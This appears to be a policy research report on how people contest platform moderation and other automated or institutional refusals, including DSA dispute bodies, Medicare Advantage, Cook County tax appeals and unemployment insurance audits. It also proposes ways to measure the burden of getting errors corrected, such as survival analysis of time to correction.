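Appeals Centre Europe handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. It started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded to review its moderation decisions (Tech Policy Press, 2025). Users open an account on the centre's website and fill in a form in one of seven languages. They have six months to challenge a removal or suspension.

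From April 2025 to March 2026 it received more than 24,000 disputes. About 12,400 were eligible, and the rest were outside its remit or lacked information. For example, it doesn't accept cases about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material. People whom a platform wrongly accuses of sharing such material have to seek help elsewhere, even though the accusation is among the worst a platform can make. Such mistakes may not be rare. When Facebook users complained about removals under its rules on child exploitation and nudity, Meta restored the post 46% of the time.

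Appeals Centre Europe made 10,285 decisions during the year, after an average of 65 days, and ruled for the user in 88% of them. But 7,378 of the decisions (72%) were defaults, made in the user's favor because the platform hadn't supplied the content within 30 days. The centre makes default decisions without judging whether the platform was right, so someone who lost an account for praising violence would get the same ruling as someone who had done nothing wrong.

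Its staff disagreed with the platform in 1,714 (59%) of the 2,907 cases where they did review the content, though even that figure combines very different disputes.

| Type of dispute | Eligible disputes | Decisions after review | Platform lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post left up after someone reported it | nearly 5,000 | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| User's own post removed | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
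| User's own account suspended | more than 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |

About 1,350 of the 1,714 wins concerned posts that a platform had left up. Only about 350 went to people who had lost their own post or account, and these people won roughly half of their reviewed cases. The 59% therefore mainly measures how often platforms wrongly leave up reported posts.

The share of default decisions also depends on who has the evidence. If a post is still online, the reviewers can follow a link and judge it without the platform's help. About a third of the decisions on such posts were defaults, compared with about two-thirds for removed posts, which the reviewers usually can't see unless the platform sends them.

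Users do much worse when they ask Meta itself to reconsider a post it has left up. Only 10% of those complaints on Facebook and 8% on Instagram led to a removal, while Appeals Centre Europe ruled against Facebook in 55% of such cases and against Instagram in 71%. The two sets of cases differ, so the gap doesn't mean that Meta wrongly rejects most complaints. More than 1,000 of the disputes that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed came from three organisations that campaign against hate speech and can pick clear examples. One of them, digiQ in Slovakia, won 84% of its reviewed cases. Most of its disputes concerned hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that the platforms hadn't assessed at all.

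### Suspended accounts

People can lose years of photos, contact with friends or an income when a platform suspends their account. Appeals Centre Europe began taking suspension disputes on all its platforms in June 2025, and by March 2026 it had received more than 14,000 requests. More than 5,000 were eligible, but it could review fewer than 150. It overturned 35% of those suspensions, so about 50 people won after a review, fewer than one in 250 of those who had asked for one. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases.

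The 35% is a poor guide to how many suspensions are wrong, because the platforms decide which cases can be reviewed. They may find it easiest to send posts that clearly broke the rules, which would make the suspensions look more accurate than they are. The rate could instead be too high if the people who go to an outside body tend to have strong cases.

In one of the wrongful suspensions, TikTok had suspended a Romanian user's account for hate speech. The user appealed to Appeals Centre Europe in March 2025, but TikTok didn't supply the post until May. The reviewers found that the post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group, and recommended that TikTok restore it and remove the strike, or recorded violation, from the account. TikTok later told them it had done so.

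The user didn't have to collect any proof, because the decisive evidence was a post that TikTok already had. The burden was mostly finding the dispute body, filling in its form and waiting. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't say when TikTok carried out the ruling, so the full time to correction is unknown.

Most people who ask Appeals Centre Europe to review a suspension get no decision, because their cases aren't eligible. Most eligible cases end in a default decision, which doesn't oblige the platform to reopen the account. Appeals Centre Europe hears from frustrated users every week. Meta's users may eventually have another option. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* describes how the board's work is expanding to cover Meta's decisions to disable accounts, which the board had not reviewed before.

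### Rulings that platforms don't carry out

The best figures on what happens after a ruling come from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. Its *Article 21 of the DSA in Practice* announces a discussion of its first transparency report, which covers 8,749 proceedings about TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, LinkedIn and Pinterest. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* summarises the report's results. Eder and Russo, who work for User Rights, wrote it with three people from Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice. Both organisations benefit if platforms take outside review seriously.

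User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, and in 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review. It too had to rule on many cases without seeing the evidence. In cases where it expected the platform to supply restricted content, it based 66% of its decisions on missing information, and nearly all of those favored the user.

User Rights measures the effect of its work in two ways. The first is how often the platform ends up treating the content as User Rights recommended, including cases where User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing needed to change. This rate was 64.9% overall, near 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta's platforms. The second is how often complainants got what they wanted, either because the platform gave in early or because it carried out a ruling. That happened in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than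 7% at Meta.

Suppose a dispute body closes 100 cases. It agrees with the platform in 20, the platform concedes before a ruling in 10, and the body rules for the user in the other 70. If the platform carries out 14 of those 70 rulings, the first measure is 44% and the second is 24%. Users have won 80 cases, counting the early concessions, but in only 24 have they had a post or account restored or a harmful post removed.

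Meta reports a higher figure for Facebook. Of the 491 outside rulings it received in the first half of 2025, 295 went against it, and it says it implemented the decision in 32% of disputes. That is about 157 rulings if the 32% refers to all 491, or about 94 if it refers only to those Meta lost. Meta's figure and User Rights' 13% could both be right, because the 13% covers only User Rights' own cases and includes Instagram. Meta took a median of 42.5 hours to deal with a ruling after receiving it, so it seems to reject most of them quickly.

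Appeals Centre Europe has trouble finding out what platforms do with its rulings. It sent them more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three campaign groups and knows of only a handful that they carried out. The platforms rejected the others or didn't respond. In March 2026 another organisation, Vigilia Tech, submitted hundreds of disputes about racist posts made on Instagram during or after a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. Appeals Centre Europe ruled against Meta in all 20 cases it had reviewed by the time of its report, but several of the posts were still online.

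TikTok carried out the ruling for the Romanian user but did not carry out one about an AI-manipulated video of a newsreader talking about Russian missile attacks on Ukraine. A media development organisation disputed the video in March 2026, and Appeals Centre Europe decided that it broke TikTok's policy on AI-generated content. The video was still online in mid-April.

If statistics covered only rulings, a ruling in the user's favor would count as a success even if the platform ignored it. The DSA requires platforms to report the share of rulings they implement, but a person deciding whether to appeal also needs to know how often users get their posts and accounts back.

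### The platforms' objections

Platforms give several reasons for not sending content. Sometimes they say they can't find it, even when the user has supplied the details they had agreed were necessary. This may be true, since Eder and colleagues note that some platforms struggle to trace a moderation decision from start to finish, but a platform that can't find the reason for a ban is itself at fault. In other cases the platform sends something of little use, such as the short description on the user's profile.

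According to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases* (2025), a YouTube spokesperson said that Appeals Centre Europe lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data, and pointed to YouTube's own appeals system. *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reports that YouTube also "strongly" disputed the findings of the centre's first report, because the centre hadn't reviewed all the content in question. That criticism is fair for any figure that includes default decisions, but weak coming from YouTube, which had withheld the content. YouTube and the centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has begun to send content, though it still maintains that the DSA doesn't cover comments.

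Platforms could make a better argument about suspensions. Appeals Centre Europe asks for the last piece of content that supposedly broke the rules, but most eligible suspension cases involved rules about accounts rather than posts. If a platform suspends an account for behaviour that looks automated, there may be no offending post to send. The platform might also want to keep its detection methods secret from spammers, but it could still explain its reasons to the Appeals Centre in confidence.

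Platforms are also entitled to disagree with a ruling. Appeals Centre Europe judges whether a decision followed the platform's own rules, with reference to human rights, and a platform may sincerely read those rules differently. Refusing to carry out a default decision is easier to defend, because nobody has checked whether the user was right. If platforms reopened every account after a default, some scammers would get theirs back. Such refusals may partly explain Meta's low rate at User Rights, if many of the rulings against it were defaults.

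At the moment, though, a platform has little reason to hand over evidence, because doing so allows a proper review that it may lose, while withholding it leads only to a default decision that it can ignore. Serious failures in a platform's own complaint system are riskier because they can lead to fines of up to 6% of global revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026). Platforms, dispute bodies, regulators and the Commission have been discussing common standards for disputes handled outside the platforms in 2026. A deadline for handing over evidence would help users only if platforms faced a penalty for missing it.

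## What can the success rate of appeals tell us about errors?

A high success rate on appeal can go with a very high error rate or a fairly low one. In Michigan, 92% of appealed fraud findings were not upheld, and when the state reviewed the findings its software had made alone, 85% were wrong. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) reports that insurers reversed about 75% of the refusals appealed between 2014 and 2016. But when outside experts checked a random sample of prior authorization refusals from June 2019, they found that only 13% of the requests had met Medicare's coverage rules.

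The years differ, but probably not by enough to explain such a gap. An overturn rate covers only the refusals that people appealed, while an error rate has to cover all refusals.

### What appeals leave unknown

Call the appeal rate a and the overturn rate s, and let u be the share of unappealed refusals that were wrong. If reviewers always reach the right answer, then:

share of refusals that were wrong = a × s + (1 − a) × u

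The first term is the share of refusals that were wrong and were reversed on appeal, and the second is the share that were wrong but never appealed. Appeal records give a and s, but not u. Since u is between 0 and 1, the share of refusals that were wrong is between a × s and a × s + (1 − a).

For refused nursing facility admissions, HHS OIG found an appeal rate of 18% and an overturn rate of 95%. So between 17.1% and 99.1% of the refusals were wrong. The lower bound (0.18 × 0.95 = 0.171) applies if all the refusals that nobody appealed were right, and the upper bound (0.171 + 0.82 = 0.991) applies if they were all wrong.

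The range is 82 points wide because 82% of the refusals went unappealed. A different overturn rate would move the range up or down without narrowing it. At 50%, it would run from 9% to 91%. Anyone who quotes 95% as the error rate is assuming that the unappealed refusals were wrong as often as the appealed ones.

The same calculation works for other decisions:

| Decisions | Appealed | Appeals won | Wrong, at least | Wrong, at most |
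|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing facility refusals | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation refusals | about a third | 43% | about 14% | about 81% |
| Kaiser's prior authorization refusals | 1.6% | 51% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Instagram account closures (excluding integrity and fraud) | about half | 51% | about 26% | about 76% |

We can learn almost nothing about Kaiser's error rate from its appeals, because so few members appealed. Instagram's error rate can't be very low or very high, provided that Meta's reviewers judged the complaints correctly. The possible error rates for nursing facilities and inpatient rehabilitation overlap so much that we can't tell from appeals which kind of care insurers wrongly refuse more often, even though one overturn rate is more than twice the other.

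The lower bound can still be useful. If at least one in six nursing facility refusals was wrong, insurers have a problem regardless of how many of the others were wrong.

### Which refusals people appeal

People usually know something about their own case, so those with strong cases might appeal and those with weak cases might not. Then u would be well below s. But u could also be higher than s if the people whose cases have the clearest errors are too ill or too badly informed to appeal.

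The best-known theory of which disputes people pursue comes from a paper about lawsuits, George Priest and Benjamin Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). They argued that the cases that reach trial are an unusual sample, because both sides try to predict the result and settle if their predictions are close. Suppose $10,000 is at stake and a trial would cost the two sides $3,000 more in total than a settlement. If the plaintiff puts her chance of winning at 90% and the defendant puts it at 80%, they disagree by only $1,000 about what the case is worth, so both can do better by settling. They go to trial only if her estimate is more than 30 percentage points above the defendant's.

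Such disagreements are rare when a case is one-sided and more common when it is borderline. Plaintiffs should therefore win about half of all trials, whether most of the original claims were good or bad. If appeals worked the same way, we could infer almost nothing about the error rate from an overturn rate near 50%.

Appeals against refusals don't fit the theory well. A patient can't usually bargain with her insurer for 60% of a nursing facility stay. She may have far more to lose than the insurer, and Priest and Klein expected the success rate to move away from half when the stakes are unequal. The theory also assumes that both sides can estimate the result, which someone with a vague refusal letter can hardly do.

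Settlements also enter the statistics differently. A strong lawsuit that the defendant settles never counts as a win at trial, but when an insurer gives in to a strong appeal, it records a reversal. That could push the overturn rate far above 50%.

Experimental evidence also suggests that people choose their appeals imperfectly. In *School Choice with Appeals* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Ortega, 2026), 1,022 participants ranked schools in a laboratory game, an algorithm assigned the places, and some participants could then appeal. They were more likely to appeal when the rules clearly supported them or when they valued the school highly. But they failed to file about three in ten of the appeals that were certain to get them a better place, and they filed many that could not succeed. An institution therefore can't treat the absence of an appeal as evidence that its decision was right.

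### Reversals without a mistake

A successful appeal doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong. In England, an appeal panel must admit a child if the school misapplied its admission rules, but it can also admit a child if the family's reasons outweigh the school's case against taking another pupil. In Northern Ireland, an appeal can succeed only if the school misapplied its rules. The same success rate would therefore point to more errors in Northern Ireland than in England.

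Success rates also depend on how strict the test is. English law makes it harder to win an appeal that would push an infant class above 30 pupils. Cerrone and colleagues report that 9.7% of appeals over infant classes succeeded in 2024/25, compared with 28.3% for other primary classes. For secondary schools, local success rates ranged from zero to 95% (39 of 41 appeals in Sunderland). Some areas had few appeals, but the range seems more likely to come from differences in how panels judge appeals than from equally large differences in how often schools break their own rules.

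Some reversals also result from the missing paperwork that insurers complain about. In those cases, the refusal was correct based on the file but wrong about the patient. If half of the nursing facility reversals depended on new documents, the share of refusals that were wrong based on the file would be between about 9% and 91%, instead of between 17% and 99%.

But insurers sometimes blame denials on missing documents they don't need. HHS OIG describes an insurer that refused a patient Botox for incontinence and asked for records of her earlier treatment, which her doctor had already sent. In other cases, the insurer asked for more test results even though the file already showed the patient needed the treatment.

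Asking for documents before deciding helps only if they are missing. If staff or software overlooked them, asking again just gives the doctor more work. Reviewers could tell these cases apart by recording whether each reversal relied on evidence that the first decision-maker didn't have.

### When reviewers make mistakes

The bounds also depend on reviewers deciding correctly. They fail if reviewers reverse decisions without examining them, as dispute bodies do in default decisions, or if they leave wrong decisions in place.

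*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether experts correct a wrong score less fully when they think it came from AI. The researchers gave 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a score of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the pupil's five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out the right score. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the pupil deserved 8 and the 5 was too harsh. Others saw only one, so the pupil deserved 2 and the 5 was too generous. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an algorithm, then asked for the teacher's own score.

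When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' scores were off by an average of 1.59 points if they thought it came from an algorithm and 1.39 if they thought it came from a colleague. After adjustment for differences among the teachers, the estimated effect of the AI label was 0.30 points, a 22% increase in the remaining error. The label made no significant difference when the 5 was too generous. The overly harsh score is more like a wrongly refused benefit, because in both cases the reviewer has to give someone more than the first decision did.

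The teachers' performance is worrying even without the AI label. They had the answers marked for them, and on average they still left nearly half of the three-point error in place.

It is less clear why the label mattered. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of its effect on harsh scores to teachers' belief in the algorithm's competence. But they also report that teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's in both the harsh and the generous versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

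The experiment probably can't predict how often reviewers of real appeals make mistakes. Real files are more complicated than a marked exercise, and the reviewers may be short of time. But they know that someone disputes the decision, which might make them check it more carefully.

When reviewers miss errors, the overturn rate understates how many of the appealed decisions were wrong. Insurers reversed 43% of the inpatient rehabilitation refusals that patients appealed. If they missed one in five of the wrong refusals and never reversed a correct one, about 54% of the appealed refusals were wrong. Reviewers can also err in the appellant's favour. An insurer might approve a doubtful request because disputing it would cost more than the treatment, which would make its original refusals look less accurate than they were.

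### Property tax appeals in Cook County

Property assessments are unusual because researchers can check many of them without relying on appeals. When a home sells, the price shows roughly what the assessor should have valued it at.

*Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) used sale prices to study assessments in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The county bases property taxes on these estimates of home value. For years it had over-assessed cheaper homes relative to expensive ones, so owners of cheaper homes paid a higher effective tax rate. In 2021 the county assessor introduced a machine-learning model in Chicago, with more detailed data on each home's location. The average error in Chicago's assessments fell from 40% in 2018 to 28% in 2021, and the relative over-assessment of cheaper homes fell by about half. The model reached the suburbs over the next two years, but the relative over-assessment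 of cheaper homes didn't change there.

From 2021 to 2024, owners appealed about 13% of assessments to the assessor's office, and about half of those who appealed got a lower value. The average reduction across all these appeals was 4.6%. If the county assessed one home at about 2.7 times the value of another, the owner of the higher-valued home was 6.5 percentage points more likely to appeal and, among those who appealed, 23 points more likely to get a reduction.

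Owners in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents were less likely to appeal or to hire a professional to do it for them. When they did appeal, they won more often and got somewhat larger reductions, perhaps because they appealed only when the over-assessment was obvious.

From the appeals alone, we could conclude only that the county had set between 7% and 93% of its valuations too high. Sale prices show that it over-assessed cheaper homes relative to expensive ones, but an official who looked only at who appealed and won might think that it mainly over-assessed expensive homes.

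Part of this contrast may come from how Liu measured it. The appeals analysis ranks homes by their assessed value, and a home can have a high assessed value because the assessor overvalued it. Liu also couldn't observe how many owners who didn't appeal had been over-assessed.

Since owners of expensive homes gained most from appealing, their appeals could have cancelled the benefit of the new model for owners of cheaper homes. To test this, Liu measured how the ratio of assessed value to sale price changes with the price. In 2020 the slope was −0.43 in Chicago, so a home worth 10% more had a ratio about 4% lower. A slope of zero would mean the county assessed cheap and expensive homes at the same share of their price. The reform moved the slope 0.216 closer to zero, and the improvement was the same size after both stages of appeal.

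Appeals changed too few home values, and by too little, to remove much of the unfairness that remained. In Liu's sample of homes sold from 2018 to 2022, the final value differed from the original for 15% of homes, and the average reduction across all homes was 1.2%. Appeals hadn't corrected the old system's bias against cheaper homes either, since the slope in 2020 was almost identical before and after appeals.

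### Checking a random sample

Most refusals have no sale price to compare them with, so someone has to re-examine a sample. Suppose experts reviewed 400 randomly chosen, unappealed nursing facility refusals and found that 80 (20%) were wrong. The estimated share of all refusals that were wrong would then be 0.171 + 0.82 × 0.20, or about 33.5%. If the experts and the appeal reviewers were right, the margin of error would be about 3 points either way, which would narrow the range of possible error rates from 82 points to about 6. The sample would have to be random, because if experts checked only cases that had attracted complaints, the estimate would again depend on who chose to complain.

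HHS OIG did something similar for its 2022 report on Medicare Advantage. It randomly selected 250 refused prior authorization requests and 250 refused payment requests from one week's decisions by 15 of the largest insurers, then excluded 70 ineligible cases. Specialists in Medicare's rules reviewed the remaining files, and doctors assessed medical need where necessary. They found that 13% of the refused prior authorization requests and 18% of the refused payment requests had met the rules.

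The sample included refusals whether or not anyone had appealed them, so the 13% directly estimates the share of refusals that were wrong, which the formula can only place within a range. In 2018 insurers refused 1.5 million prior authorization requests and reversed 86,193 of those refusals on appeal, which gives a lower bound of 5.7%. If the overturn rate was still about 75%, people appealed about 8% of refusals, and the upper bound was 98%.

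These figures also give a rough estimate of the share of unappealed refusals that were wrong. It is about 8% if the experts would have agreed with every reversal on appeal, and about 14% if they would have agreed with none. The estimate is rough because the figures come from different years, but even 14% is far below the 75% overturn rate. In this case, people do seem to have appealed refusals that were much more likely to be wrong than the average refusal.

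Most of the wrong refusals nevertheless remained in force. Advisory Board (2022) reports that the insurers reversed only about 3% of their prior authorization refusals. They made some of the corrections only because inspectors had asked for the file. One such request led an insurer to discover that its payment software had been choosing the wrong tax number for a provider, an error that may have affected 163 other bills. The insurer could have found and corrected those bills without anyone appealing them.

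The 13% may be too low. If a doctor thought the patient had needed the treatment, a panel of three doctors discussed the case, but a doctor who agreed with the refusal didn't have to consult anyone. This procedure was more likely to catch mistaken findings against the insurer than mistaken findings in its favour. It also wasn't always clear what counted as wrong. One insurer had refused a CT scan because the patient hadn't had an X-ray first. Medicare has no such requirement, but its guidance didn't make clear whether insurers could add one.

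Unemployment insurance has long had a permanent audit of refusals. O'Rourke (2025), in *Workers Denied*, explains that the audit covers at least 150 cases a year in each state for each of three kinds of refusal: those based on a worker's past earnings, the reason for leaving a job, and continuing conditions such as looking for work. Investigators interview people and collect new information, so they can find refusals that were reasonable given the file but factually wrong.

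Over ten years, between 9% and 19% of refusals were improper. Nationally, 11.3% of refusals based on past earnings were improper in 2023, compared with 25.6% in California and 34.8% in Georgia. Wrong wage records, like the warehouse wages in the invented childcare case, accounted for 98% of Georgia's errors in these refusals.

California shows why an audit needs to separate errors from wrong results. More than 97% of its refusals based on earnings contained an error, often because the state hadn't properly checked whether the worker qualified on more recent wages. Usually the worker wouldn't have qualified anyway, so the refusal was still the right result.

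The audit also produces an adjusted rate, which leaves out improper refusals that an appeal or the agency had already corrected. Comparing the two rates shows how many errors were still uncorrected when investigators arrived. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) gives state agencies instructions for completing the 2025 cases, which suggests that the agencies do much of the checking themselves. This makes the audit less independent than HHS OIG's review.

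In a specimen report for a fictional state, the U.S. Department of Labor gives an improper denial rate of 11.55% and an adjusted rate of 10.55%, which implies that fewer than one in ten improper denials had been corrected. But the specimen covers only 128 cases, with a margin of error of about 6 points, so a real state would need a larger sample, or several years of data, to measure such a small difference reliably.

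Neither HHS OIG's overall figures nor the unemployment figures break down refusals by the role software played. An auditor could do this by recording what the software recommended in each sampled case. The reviewers should see that recommendation only after reaching their own answer, because the Greek teachers left much of a harsh score in place when they thought it came from an algorithm.

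## How could the burden of correction be expressed as a number?

An audit can show how many decisions were wrong, but there is no standard formula for measuring what it takes to reverse them. The closest precedents come from machine learning, where researchers have measured how hard it is for people to get a favorable decision from a classifier, software that sorts them into groups such as "approve" and "refuse".

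### Social burden and the cost of recourse

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, examined how people adapt to a decision rule, for example by opening extra credit lines to raise their credit scores. They define a classifier's social burden as the average cost that qualified people would have to bear before it accepts them:

social burden = E[b(x) | y = 1]

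Here E means the average, and y = 1 means the person is qualified, which in lending means she would repay. The term b(x) is the lowest cost for someone with characteristics x to reach a profile the classifier accepts. It is zero for anyone the classifier already accepts.

Suppose a bank lends to people with a credit score of at least 58 out of 100. Four borrowers who would all repay have scores of 70, 60, 55 and 45. The first two already qualify, and the others need 3 and 13 more points. If every point takes the same effort, the social burden is the average, 4 points. If the bank raises its threshold to 65 because it suspects that people are inflating their scores, the social burden rises to 8.75 points. Milli and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about the effort needed to raise a score, an institution can't become more accurate by guarding against such behaviour without raising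 the burden on qualified people.

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) measures the cost of recourse, which is the smallest change a refused person would have to make in her circumstances to be accepted. It counts only changes she could actually make, such as paying off a debt. Its audits measure a change by how far it moves her relative to other people. A cost of 0.20 means she has to move at least 20 percentiles on at least one characteristic, for example from the 40th to the 60th percentile for savings.

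In one experiment, researchers trained several models on the records of 30,000 credit card holders and varied a setting that limits how many characteristics a model uses. The models' error rates hardly differed, but the median cost of recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39. Some models also relied on whether someone had ever defaulted on a loan, which left people with no way to win approval.

Neither of these costs measures contestation, because both measure how much a person must change to get a different result from the classifier. For the woman in the invented childcare case, the cost of recourse would be a fall in income, and it would leave out the work of getting somebody else's wages removed from her record. Two agencies that used the same software on the same applicants would also get identical figures, even if one took much longer to correct its errors.

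Social burden is the closer precedent because it covers only people who should be approved. Ustun and colleagues average the difficulty of recourse over everyone the model refuses, whether or not the refusal was correct.

### Hours spent and errors left in force

The following formulas are an illustration devised for this purpose, not an established method. They use four quantities:

- w is the share of decisions that wrongly go against someone.
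- a is the share of the people affected who contest the decision.
- s is the share of those people who succeed.
- h is the average number of hours that each of them spends, whether or not they win.

For 10,000 decisions:

hours spent = 10,000 × w × a × h

uncorrected errors = 10,000 × w × (1 − a × s)

Here, a and s cover only people with wrong decisions, whereas in the earlier formula for error rates they covered everyone refused. If a fifth of the unappealed nursing facility refusals were wrong, as in the earlier example, patients appealed 18% of all refusals but about 51% of the wrong ones. An auditor would therefore have to estimate w and a from a random sample of decisions, and h from a survey. The survey should also ask about phone calls and informal complaints, because Freiesleben and colleagues expect people to settle most disputes over algorithmic decisions by negotiating with the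 decision maker rather than in court.

Compare two systems that each make 10,000 decisions:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 200 (w = 2%) | 100 (w = 1%) |
| People who contest them | 200 (a = 100%) | 30 (a = 30%) |
| Hours each person spends | 0.5 | 20 |
| Total hours spent | 100 | 600 |
| Errors corrected | 190 (s = 95%) | 20 (s = two-thirds) |
| Uncorrected errors | 10 | 80 |
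| Hours spent per corrected error | about 0.5 | 30 |

System B makes half as many errors, so it would score better on accuracy. But it leaves eight times as many people with a wrong decision, and people spend six times as many hours contesting its decisions.

Total hours are misleading on their own. If System B made appeals so exhausting that nobody tried, the hours would fall to zero and all 100 errors would remain uncorrected. A smaller change would be harder to notice. Suppose System B's operator asked for more paperwork, so that an appeal took 30 hours and only 10% of the people affected appealed. Total hours would halve to 300, while uncorrected errors would rise from 80 to about 93.

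Improvements can increase the total hours people spend on appeals. If an appeal took 10 hours and 90% of the people affected contested, they would spend 900 hours in total, 50% more than before, but only 40 errors would remain. The number of uncorrected errors isn't enough by itself either, because an agency could reduce it to zero while making every family spend 200 hours on an appeal. Reports should always give the two figures together.

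Another safeguard follows from Milli and colleagues' definition of social burden, which includes the cost that a qualified person would have to bear even if she decides it isn't worth it. The equivalent here is the time it would take if everyone with a wrong decision contested it, or 10,000 × w × h. That comes to 100 hours for System A and 2,000 for System B, and it doesn't shrink when people give up. However, h comes from the people who persisted, and the others might have needed longer. If nobody contests, the only way to measure h is to have testers take a planted error through the whole process.

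### Time to correction

A person can spend half an hour on an appeal and then wait a year for the result, so the time to correction needs its own figure. The median time for errors an agency has already corrected is usually too short, because the slowest cases are the most likely to be unfinished.

Suppose five people are wrongly refused on different dates. The agency has corrected three of the refusals, after 10, 30 and 60 days. The other two are still waiting, one after 20 days and the other after 40. The median wait in the three corrected cases is 30 days.

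Medical researchers have the same problem when they study how long patients live, because some patients are still alive when the study ends. Their solution, survival analysis, keeps each unfinished case in the count for as long as it has lasted so far. The usual method, called the Kaplan–Meier estimator, goes through the corrections in order:

- On day 10, the agency corrects one of five cases, which leaves 80% uncorrected.
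- By day 30, three cases have lasted long enough to count, and the agency corrects one of them. Two-thirds of 80% is 53%.
- By day 60, only one case has lasted long enough, and the agency corrects it, which leaves 0%.

The uncorrected share first drops below half on day 60, so the estimated median is 60 days, twice the median of the finished cases. Five cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, but dropping unfinished cases biases the median downward in larger samples too. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, simulated 1,000 cases, just under a third of them unfinished. The true median was 25 units of time. The Kaplan–Meier estimate was 25.09, while dropping the unfinished cases gave 22.06.

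#### People who give up

People who have given up should be counted differently from those who are still waiting. Suppose the person who had waited 20 days gave up on that day. If the agency still listed her as waiting, the calculation above wouldn't change, and it would imply that everyone gets a correction within 60 days. Since she won't get one, the correct estimate is that 80% do. Statisticians call her giving up a competing event because it prevents the event they are studying.

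Confusing the two can cause large errors. Alligon and colleagues cite a study of relapse after stem cell transplants, in which some patients died without relapsing. When researchers treated the dead as if they could still relapse, they estimated a 51.5% chance of relapse within five years, but the correct estimate was 31.6%.

Death is also a competing event in appeals. The US Government Accountability Office's *Social Security Disability* (2020) found that 109,725 people, or 1.2% of the applicants it studied, died before getting a final decision on their disability benefit appeals between fiscal years 2008 and 2019. Officials and judges, not AI, made the decisions being appealed, and some of the refusals were probably right. But a median based on completed appeals would leave out everyone who died waiting.

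When most people give up, there is no median time to correction for the whole group. System B's 20 successful appellants might have a median of 60 days, but most of the 100 people with wrong decisions never get a correction. It would be clearer to report the share of errors the agency corrects within 30 days, 90 days and a year, along with the shares of people still waiting and people who have given up.

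#### Starting and stopping the clock

Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, used survival analysis to study how long Wikipedia keeps citing scientific papers that journals have withdrawn. By October 2024, editors had corrected 484 of the 762 citations that needed fixing. The median time to correction, with the uncorrected citations included in the analysis, was 1,344 days, or more than three and a half years.

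Shi and colleagues measured the time from when a paper was both retracted and cited until editors removed the citation or added a warning to the main text. They counted only changes that lasted. A bot's warning in the reference list didn't count, because many readers would never see it, but editors tended to fix citations sooner after the bot had flagged them.

An agency could likewise stop the clock only when the money arrives and keeps arriving, which in the childcare case was day 195.

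The choice of cases matters as much as how they are timed. If an auditor studies the disputes that are open on 1 January, her sample will include too many long ones, because the agency has already closed most of the quick ones. Alligon and colleagues warn that ignoring such late entry into the study makes times look longer than they are. The auditor can avoid this by starting with a list of wrong decisions and following each one from the date it was made.

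### Steps and documents

The woman in the childcare case needed six attempts and 14 documents. An auditor can check such counts against a case file more easily than hours of work.

The number of steps matters because people can drop out at each one. If one in five gives up at every step, about half will complete a three-step process (0.8³ = 51%), but only about a quarter will complete six steps (0.8⁶ = 26%).

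Documents vary in how hard they are to get. Downloading twelve bank statements might take ten minutes, while getting one letter from a company that has never heard of you could take weeks. Counting documents would therefore be less useful than counting how many organisations the person has to approach and how many of the documents the agency could have obtained itself.

An agency could also ask whether it needs each document. Milli and colleagues give the example of a university that stops requiring standardised tests because the scores hardly improve its choice of students. Taking the tests can cost applicants hundreds of dollars. Similarly, if the last six bank statements almost never change the result of an appeal, the agency could stop asking for them.

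Some people have no way to appeal. A simple count would give them zero steps and zero documents, which would look like no burden. Ustun and colleagues avoid a similar problem by reporting the share of people who have any recourse separately from how difficult that recourse is. An auditor should likewise report the share of people who have no route to a correction separately from the burden on everyone else.

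### Differences between groups

Milli and colleagues call the difference in social burden between two groups the social gap. In the bank example, suppose the borrowers with scores of 70 and 55 belong to one group and those with 60 and 45 to another. At a threshold of 58, their average burdens are 1.5 and 6.5 points, so the gap is 5 points. Raising the threshold to 65 increases both groups' average burdens, to 5 and 12.5 points, and widens the gap to 7.5 points.

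Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in a sample of 301,536 US credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. If raising a score by one point is equally hard for everyone, the gap in burden between the two groups grows as the threshold rises. They also prove that a gap can arise between groups with identical scores if one group finds it harder to raise them.

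The training data can also create a gap. Ustun and colleagues trained one credit model on people of all ages and another only on people aged 35 or over. Among young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 with the first model and 0.66 with the second.

A comparison of corrections between groups has to combine how many people contest with how many succeed. In Cook County, owners in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents appealed their property assessments less often but won more often. Liu estimated that, for similarly assessed homes, owners in a neighbourhood with only Black and Hispanic residents would appeal 5.4 percentage points less often and win 7.7 points more often than owners in a neighbourhood with none.

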